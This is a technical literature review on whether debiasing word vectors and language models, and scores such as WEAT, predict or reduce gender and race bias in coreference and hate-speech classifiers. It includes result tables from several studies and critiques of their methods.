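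A positive correlation does not necessarily mean that debiasing makes errors more equal, either. With the original vectors, the classifiers' recall was 6 points lower for hate against men than for hate against women, so the gap was −6. If the gap falls as the WEAT score falls, debiasing pushes it further below zero. Taken at face value, the positive correlation for Attract-Repel therefore means that debiasing widened a gap that already favoured women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues count only positive gaps as unfair, since they treat men as the privileged group. Under FNED, which measures the size of the gap but not its direction, the same change would count as more bias.

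Before debiasing, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Both classifiers labeled the same test tweets, so differences in how common hate was cannot explain the reversal. If debiasing lowered precision for tweets targeting men by 4 points relative to tweets targeting women, the gap would shrink from 10 to 6 points with fastText but grow from 4 to 8 with word2vec.

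In Spanish, the classifiers detected hate against women better than hate against migrants, with F1 scores in the high 80s and low 60s respectively. WEAT did not correlate positively with the gender gaps in any condition, and for fastText it had a moderate negative correlation with the precision gap. For migrants, WEAT correlated positively only with the recall gap, and only when the researchers balanced the text for fastText. They think this was probably noise, because they had fewer data points for Spanish.

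### Why the study left out GN-GloVe

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out GN-GloVe and hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had found that these methods do not change which words cluster together. The team expected such methods to change WEAT scores superficially without changing bias in the finished system. They used dataset balancing and Attract-Repel instead, and plots of the resulting vectors confirmed that both methods change the clusters.

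Their study therefore does not test GN-GloVe, and coreference experiments contradict the reason for leaving it out. In tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, hard debiasing and the full GN-GloVe vectors reduced the gap on the harder WinoBias sentences by 32% to 59%. Vectors can evidently make a coreference system less biased even when they keep most of their old clusters.

WEAT scores also predicted GN-GloVe's effect poorly in Wang and colleagues' tests. GN-GloVe reduced the gap on the harder sentences by more than half, although its WEAT score was no better than GloVe's for career and family words and was worse for mathematics and the arts.

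### Matching the score to the test

Katô and Miyao suggest that such mismatches arise because the scores and the tests measured different stereotypes. One WEAT test measures whether male words lie closer to "algebra" and female words closer to "poetry", while WinoBias tests whether a system links "she" to the secretary rather than the physician. Weakening the first association does not necessarily affect the second. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) gives a similar explanation for conflicting findings about language models.

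Katô and Miyao took the word lists for WEAT from the data used to test each system, so that the two kinds of metric would match. This was simple for WinoBias, which comes with lists of stereotypically male and female occupations. They compared these occupations with "he" and "him" on one side and "she" and "her" on the other.

The hate-speech data had no such lists, so they searched the tweets for words that were typical of each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

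PMI(label, word) = log₂ (word's share of all words in tweets with the label / word's average share across all labels)

The average weights each label by its share of the tweets. Suppose a fifth of the tweets are hateful, and a word makes up 0.8% of the words in hateful tweets and 0.05% of the words in the others. Its average share is 0.2 × 0.8% + 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.2%. The word is four times as common in hateful tweets as on average, so its PMI is 2.

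Katô and Miyao ignored words that occurred in fewer than ten tweets, took the 40 highest-scoring words for each label and chose from these by hand. The manual choice mattered a lot, because the candidates included "tomorrow" and "health" for tweets about men, and "movie" and "almost" for tweets about women. They kept clearly gendered words such as "boy", "king", "lady" and "wife", and added the opposite-gender version of each. The final hateful words included "evil", "idiot" and "stupid", and the harmless ones included "thanks", "win", "national" and a dash.

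They also removed several insults from the hateful list because those words are associated with women. This keeps gender and hatefulness separate in the score, but a classifier may rely on these insults to recognise attacks on women, so the score could miss part of what causes the recall gap.

For each setting, Katô and Miyao produced 45 sets of vectors: 20 by dataset balancing, 24 by Attract-Repel, and the original. The table shows Spearman (rank) correlations between WEAT scores and the systems' bias. The standard lists consist of three WEAT tests for gender and three for race, so their columns show the range of correlations.

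| Measure of the system's bias | Matched lists, word2vec | Matched lists, fastText | Standard lists, word2vec | Standard lists, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, Type 1, F1 gap | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.06 to 0.10 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| Coreference, Type 2, F1 gap | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.14 to −0.09 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech by gender, recall gap | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.15 to −0.08 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
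| Hate speech by gender, precision gap | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.08 to −0.03 | −0.25 to −0.19 |
| Hate speech by race, recall gap | −0.20 | −0.13 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Hate speech by race, precision gap | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.07 to −0.03 | −0.17 to −0.12 |

With matched lists, WEAT predicted the ranking of the coreference systems well. A second score, RNSB, correlated moderately with the same gaps (0.56 to 0.67). To compute RNSB, a program learns to separate the two lists of attribute words, such as male and female pronouns, and then classifies the target words, such as occupations. Katô and Miyao considered RNSB too unreliable for estimating the coreference gap, because systems with similar scores had very different gaps.

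The contrast with the standard lists probably exaggerates the benefit of matching the score to the test. Katô and Miyao changed both the words they measured and the words whose vectors they altered between the two comparisons. For the matched comparison, they altered occupation words and pronouns, the same words that WinoBias uses. For the standard lists, they altered words about careers, science, family and the arts. Those changes may have had little effect on the WinoBias gap, leaving little for any score to predict. Computing both versions of WEAT on the same altered vectors would separate the effect of the words measured from the effect of the words altered.

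Even with matched lists, the system was still biased when the WEAT score was zero, with an F1 gap of around 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against using WEAT in place of WinoBias.

### Why hate speech is harder to predict

In hate-speech detection, the highest correlation was 0.33, between matched WEAT and the recall gap for gender with word2vec. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in the ranking that the score accounts for, about 11%. The correlation's p-value was 0.021, the only one below 0.05 among the 96 that Katô and Miyao calculated for this task across all word lists and both scores. If no relation existed, about five of the 96 should fall below 0.05 by chance.

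However, the signs of the matched correlations suggest a weak relation. On the matched gender lists, a higher WEAT score means that male words are closer to hateful words than female words are. A classifier using such vectors should flag more tweets about men, which would raise recall for men but lower precision. The WEAT score should therefore correlate positively with the recall gap and negatively with the precision gap. For race, Katô and Miyao ordered the word lists the other way round, so they expected the opposite signs. They thought the results matched their expectations poorly because the correlations were small, but all eight matched hate-speech correlations in the table have the expected sign. These eight results are only weak evidence of a relation, since recall and precision come from the same classifiers and so are not independent.

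Random variation in training may hide part of such a relation. Katô and Miyao trained ten systems on each original set of vectors but apparently only one on each altered set. With 45 sets, a correlation must be at least about 0.3 to reach a p-value of 0.05, so the experiment could easily have missed a weaker one.

Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks may differ fundamentally. In WinoBias, the system has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations, and matched WEAT measures how close those same words are. A hate-speech classifier has to classify a whole tweet, and a tweet that contains "stupid" or "hate" is not necessarily hate speech, so a list of hateful words captures only part of the task.

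Katô and Miyao used a program to sort tweets by whether their wording sounded white or African American. The racial gap therefore concerns how people write, which is different from target bias, where the concern is whom they attack.

In *SOS*, Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022) provide more evidence that different bias scores measure different stereotypes. Their score for how closely vectors link women with swear words had almost no correlation with gender bias on WEAT, which they measured with words about topics such as family, careers and science. Vectors that show little career bias on WEAT may therefore still link women with profanity, which seems more relevant to abuse detection.

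In ordinary word2vec, this profanity score was 0.084 higher for women than for men. Hard debiasing reduced the difference to 0.001, yet the hard-debiased vectors widened the gap in false positives in Park and colleagues' convolutional network. A more relevant bias score can therefore fall almost to zero while a classifier becomes less fair.

Elsafoury and colleagues also compared five bias scores with the F1 scores of hate-speech classifiers on four collections of tweets. Only one of the 40 correlations was significant. F1 measures accuracy, so this result does not show whether the bias scores predict unequal treatment. On a collection of sexist tweets, their recurrent network scored 0.628 with ordinary word2vec and 0.638 with the hard-debiased version. A simpler network scored 0.587 with the ordinary vectors and 0.564 with the debiased ones.

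### Words about a group and texts by its members

There is even less reason to expect bias scores to predict how a classifier treats different authors. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that how vectors represent words about a group is separate from how well a system works on texts by that group's members.

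They illustrate this with an invented population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners. Each group uses four words equally often: one positive, one neutral, one generally negative, and the name of another group, which it also uses negatively. Southerners use "northern" as their second negative word, and northerners never use the word at all. A classifier trained to recognise positive, negative and neutral statements therefore learns that "northern" is negative.

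Debiasing "northern" so that it no longer suggests any sentiment would not help northerners, because the word does not appear in their texts. It would hurt southerners, because the classifier could no longer detect that they are using "northern" negatively. If every text were a single word, the classifier could misclassify up to a quarter of southerners' texts.

Debiasing would help writers from a group only if they used words for their group differently from everyone else. Cabello and colleagues reviewed research in psychology and sociology and found little support for the idea that they generally do. It may still be true of particular words or communities, but a bias score computed from vectors doesn't show who uses a word.

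Cabello and colleagues use "fairness" only for equal performance across the people who use a system. By that definition, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not measure fairness, because they grouped tweets by target rather than author. Their recall gap still reflects a harm that matters in abuse detection, because attacks that a classifier misses can hurt women, whoever wrote them. In Sun and colleagues' regression, bias scores predicted target bias but not author bias, which is consistent with this distinction, though the regression covered only nine sets of vectors.

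### What a correlation implies for one method

A strong correlation across many sets of vectors does not show that a particular debiasing method works. Suppose five sets have WEAT scores of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and coreference gaps of 11, 10, 12, 20 and 30 points. The rank correlation is 0.9, about as high as Katô and Miyao found. If the original vectors have a score of 1, debiasing them to a score of 0 reduces the gap by only one point, from 12 to 11. Most of the correlation comes from the overbiased vectors, with scores of 1.5 and 2, which nobody would use in practice.

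The relation may also depend on how a method lowers the score. Dataset balancing and Attract-Repel both change how close stereotyped words are to gendered ones, whereas GN-GloVe moves much of the gender information into one coordinate. Hard debiasing can bring WEAT to zero almost automatically, so vectors that score zero after hard debiasing may not produce the same coreference gap as vectors that score zero after Attract-Repel.

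Debiasing may still make classifiers fairer even if bias scores and classifier bias are uncorrelated. In the English hate-speech results, two methods had opposite effects, which left no overall correlation. Averaging across methods in this way could hide one that consistently reduces bias. Prost and colleagues found that strong debiasing narrowed the gender gap in an occupation classifier, and because they measured the errors directly, their finding doesn't depend on whether WEAT predicts errors.

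## Debiasing before fine-tuning in language-model classifiers

GN-GloVe cannot simply replace the word vectors in a classifier built on a language model, because the language model computes new vectors for every sentence. Researchers can instead remove gender information from the language model before training it on labelled texts. In studies from 2020 to 2023, this did little to make the finished classifiers treat men and women more equally. Those studies used older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, but tests from 2026 show that some current models still miss more abuse of women than of other groups.

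### Why GN-GloVe does not fit

A language model starts with a table of word vectors, then passes them through a stack of layers that recompute each word's vector using the other words in the text. For example, "nurse" has different vectors in "the nurse said he was tired" and "the nurse said she was tired". The later layers have adapted to the model's own table, so replacing its vectors with GN-GloVe vectors would produce poor output.

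Developers usually build a language-model classifier in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers add a classification layer and train the whole network on labelled examples. If they debias the model between the two stages, fine-tuning can undo the change, just as training a classifier can undo the debiasing of static word vectors that aren't frozen.

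SentDebias, the closest counterpart to hard debiasing, subtracts the part of the language model's vectors that lies along the main gender directions. A multiplier, γ, can scale the subtraction. Setting γ to 1 removes the gender component completely, and values above 1 reverse the association. For example, with γ = 2, a component of 0.3 becomes −0.3.

### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether bias in a pre-trained model carries over to classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, with the pronouns removed, and on the Wikipedia comments used by Dixon and colleagues.

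For occupations, the pre-trained model's bias was measured by how strongly it preferred "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she works as a nurse", and the classifier's bias by the ratio of its true positive rates for women and men. SentDebias reduced the pre-trained model's bias but hardly changed the classifier's. The classifier still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones. Even with γ = 50, the pattern of bias across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original.

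The pattern was also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93, when the researchers started from random weights instead of pre-trained ones. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce it.

For toxicity, Steed and colleagues compared false positive rates for comments containing 50 identity terms. Skipping pre-training changed the pattern more on this task (a correlation of 0.64) and modestly reduced the median bias, though not the large bias against the word "gay". Accuracy also fell from 94.3% to 67.4%, so the median bias may have fallen partly because the classifier was closer to guessing. They report no results for SentDebias on this task, and most of the 50 terms concern race, religion or sexuality. Their study therefore does not show whether removing gender bias from a language model makes a toxicity classifier fairer to women.

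### How much the task data explain

Steed and colleagues used regression to compare the pre-trained model and the fine-tuning data as possible sources of the classifier's bias. Their measures of the fine-tuning data were the share of women in each occupation and, among comments containing each identity term, the share that were toxic.

| Information in the regression | Variation explained, occupations | Variation explained, toxicity |
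|---|---|---|
| Bias of the pre-trained model | 3% | 7% |
| The same, plus the fine-tuning data | 50% | 29% |

Across the pre-trained versions of the model, a 10 percentage point higher share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. This is consistent with the earlier finding that classifiers learn gender from unbalanced labels. The 140 data points are 28 occupations repeated for five sentence templates, so they provide less evidence than 140 independent observations would.

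For the toxicity classifier, about 70% of the variation in bias remained unexplained, and the pre-trained model's bias predicted the classifier's bias about as strongly after the researchers accounted for the fine-tuning data as before. Their conclusion that the fine-tuning data explain most of the classifier's bias is therefore too strong for toxicity.

Balancing the data did not remove the bias either. When the researchers discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the pattern of bias hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94). Even with equal numbers, men and women in the same occupation, such as nursing, may describe their work differently. Gender swapping, which worked well for Park and colleagues, instead puts male and female words into the same sentences.

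For toxicity classification, the researchers removed all the identity terms from the training data. With pre-trained RoBERTa, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same (0.93), but without pre-training it was unrelated to the original (0.09). Pre-training can therefore give a classifier associations that the labelled comments do not contain.

### A correction that partly lasts

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that some bias corrections survive further training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one set of labelled data while correcting bias, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on other data without any correction.

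For hate speech, the correction penalised the model whenever removing a group name such as "muslim" changed its prediction. For gender, the correction was adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second network that predicts gender. In the table, lower figures mean less bias, but figures in different rows are not comparable.

| Test | No first round | First round without correction | First round with correction | Correction in the final round |
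|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, TPR gap by gender | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Biographies, then coreference, WinoBias gap | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | not reported |
| Hate speech on Gab, FPED for group names | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab, then Stormfront, FPED for group names | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab, FPED for group names | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |

The benefit was clearest when both rounds used posts from the social network Gab. It was smaller when one round used Gab and the other used Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and much of the improvement in that case came from the extra training rather than the correction.

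The evidence that debiasing before fine-tuning reduces gender bias is weak. A first round of training without the correction lowered the occupation gap from 13.8 to 12.6 points, and adding the correction lowered it by another 0.6, about as much as results varied between training runs. In coreference resolution, models that had a first round were more biased than the model without one. Jin and colleagues did not test gender bias in hate-speech detection.

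They also tried freezing the corrected network and training only the new classification layer. This lowered FPED from 12.2 to 7.8 when they moved the network from Stormfront to Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 in the other direction. Accuracy, measured by F1, fell in both cases, from 49.9 to 45.4 and from 56.4 to 47.3. They suggest that a frozen network is less flexible and so relies more on simple but misleading clues.

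After the corrected first round, group names had little influence on predictions, and the gradient that would change this influence was also small, so the second round initially had little tendency to restore the bias. This may be why the correction lasted better than SentDebias did. The correction taught the network to detect hate speech without relying on group names, whereas SentDebias edits vectors without reference to any task.

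### Debiasing the model or balancing the comments

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, directly compared the two approaches for toxicity classification. They fine-tuned three language models on online comments after either applying SentDebias or adding copies of the comments with the group words swapped. The gaps below are between comments about men and comments about women.

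| Model | Treatment | AUC | False positive gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | none | 0.847 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| ALBERT | SentDebias | 0.840 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| ALBERT | swapped comments | 0.848 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| BERT | none | 0.830 | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| BERT | SentDebias | 0.841 | 0.011 | 0.049 |
| BERT | swapped comments | 0.837 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| RoBERTa | none | 0.851 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
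| RoBERTa | SentDebias | 0.856 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| RoBERTa | swapped comments | 0.873 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

(The paper gives BERT's original false positive gap as 0.09 in one place and 0.008 in another. The first is probably a misprint.)

SentDebias did not lower the false positive gap in any model, and it widened BERT's true positive gap. Swapping reduced the true positive gap by 72% to 86% without lowering the AUC.

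The test probably favours swapping, because the researchers also measured the gaps on swapped comments, a limitation that Elsafoury acknowledges. The swapped training set was also more than twice as large as the original, and the researchers do not report repeated training runs. Before debiasing, the true positive gaps on the original test comments were 0.081 to 0.111, more than twice those on the swapped comments. Much of the gap on real comments therefore seems to come from differences in what people write about men and women, which swapping words in the test comments removes.

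Elsafoury and colleagues also applied SentDebias after fine-tuning. Most of the gender gaps shrank, but the AUC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

### What debiasing changes inside the model

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) examined how debiasing and toxicity training affect a language model's internal workings. They debiased GPT-2 and BERT by pre-training them further, either on gender-swapped text or with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

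For GPT-2, they started with phrases such as "The engineer said that" and divided the probability that the next word is "she" by the probability that it is "he". They then replaced "engineer" with "woman" and calculated how much this ratio rose:

total effect = (ratio with "woman" − ratio with "engineer") / ratio with "engineer"

| GPT-2 version | Total effect before toxicity training | Total effect after |
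|---|---|---|
| Not debiased | 2.865 | 0.122 |
| Gender-swapped text | 2.046 | 0.116 |
| More dropout | 1.858 | 0.092 |

Debiasing lowered the effect by 29% or 35%, while toxicity training alone lowered it by 96%. Jeoung and Diesner interpret this as a reduction in gender bias, but the model may simply have become worse at predicting pronouns. If the ratio for "engineer" is 0.5 both before and after toxicity training, replacing that word with "woman" would give a ratio of 1.93 before training but 0.56 after, so the trained model would still assign "he" a higher probability after "The woman said that".

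Changing individual neurons in GPT-2 while keeping the rest of the network fixed showed which parts of the model produce the effect. The most influential neurons were in the first two layers, including the table of word vectors. These neurons also changed most during fine-tuning, which could easily undo a correction made only there.

They tested BERT with pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. A score of 50 means the model prefers each kind equally often. The score was 57.3 for the original model, 51.9 after toxicity training and 42.4 when they debiased the model with gender-swapped text before toxicity training. They treat lower scores as better, but 42.4 is slightly further from 50 than the original score. They did not compare the classifiers' errors on comments about men and women.

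### Merging gendered words

Chen, Mhadhbi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, returned to an approach much like strong debiasing. They trained a table of word vectors that places gendered words close together, froze it, and trained a new transformer, the type of network used in language models, on top of it. For two words at distance d, the training loss for the table was

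gendered pair: α × d

unrelated pair: max(0, m − d)

The first part pulls words such as "he" and "she" together, and the second pushes unrelated words at least m apart. In the finished table, "he" and "she" differed by no more than 0.0002 in any coordinate.

A program then calculated how far all the word vectors in a sentence could move without changing the classifier's decision. If this distance is larger than the greatest distance between gendered words, swapping those words cannot change the decision.

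Chen and colleagues tested this on transformers that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The program could prove that gendered words made no difference to the decision for every sentence when the transformer had eight blocks, but for only 20% of sentences when it had ten. Both transformers were 88% accurate. A proof can fail even when exchanging the words would not change the decision, because the program considers many vectors that match no actual word. A successful proof covers only the gendered words, so job titles could still lead to unequal errors. The researchers also tested toxicity detection, but there they replaced toxic words instead of gendered ones.

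### Current toxicity and hate-speech classifiers

Another option is to make fairness part of the training. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers, including one based on BERT, with a loss that grows as the difference between prediction errors for comments about men and women increases. They report that this loss balanced accuracy between groups better than earlier losses of this kind.

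A classifier can be equally accurate for women and men and still treat them unequally. Suppose it reviews 100 toxic and 900 harmless comments about each gender. It misses 50 toxic comments about women and 10 about men, and it wrongly flags 10 harmless comments about women and 50 about men. Its accuracy is 94% for both genders, but it leaves five times as many toxic comments about women online as about men.

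Many current systems give a language model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it. This does not change the model's weights, so no task training overwrites earlier bias. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports that bias in pre-trained models such as Mistral does carry over when they are prompted, in contrast to the findings on fine-tuning.

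*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four such models in September 2026, using sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. All four averaged 95% to 97% accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 Preview missed 30 of 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.2%, compared with an average of about 0.9% for the other six groups. The difference was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash had no clear difference. The other groups included Muslims and immigrants but not men, so the test does not measure a gap between women and men.

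The models also had to explain their decisions. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. For 22 of the 30 sentences it missed, Hy4 described the attack as personal or not aimed at a group, but identified an attack on a protected group when the same sentence was about other people. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decisions.

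Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. The difference for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's difference for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.
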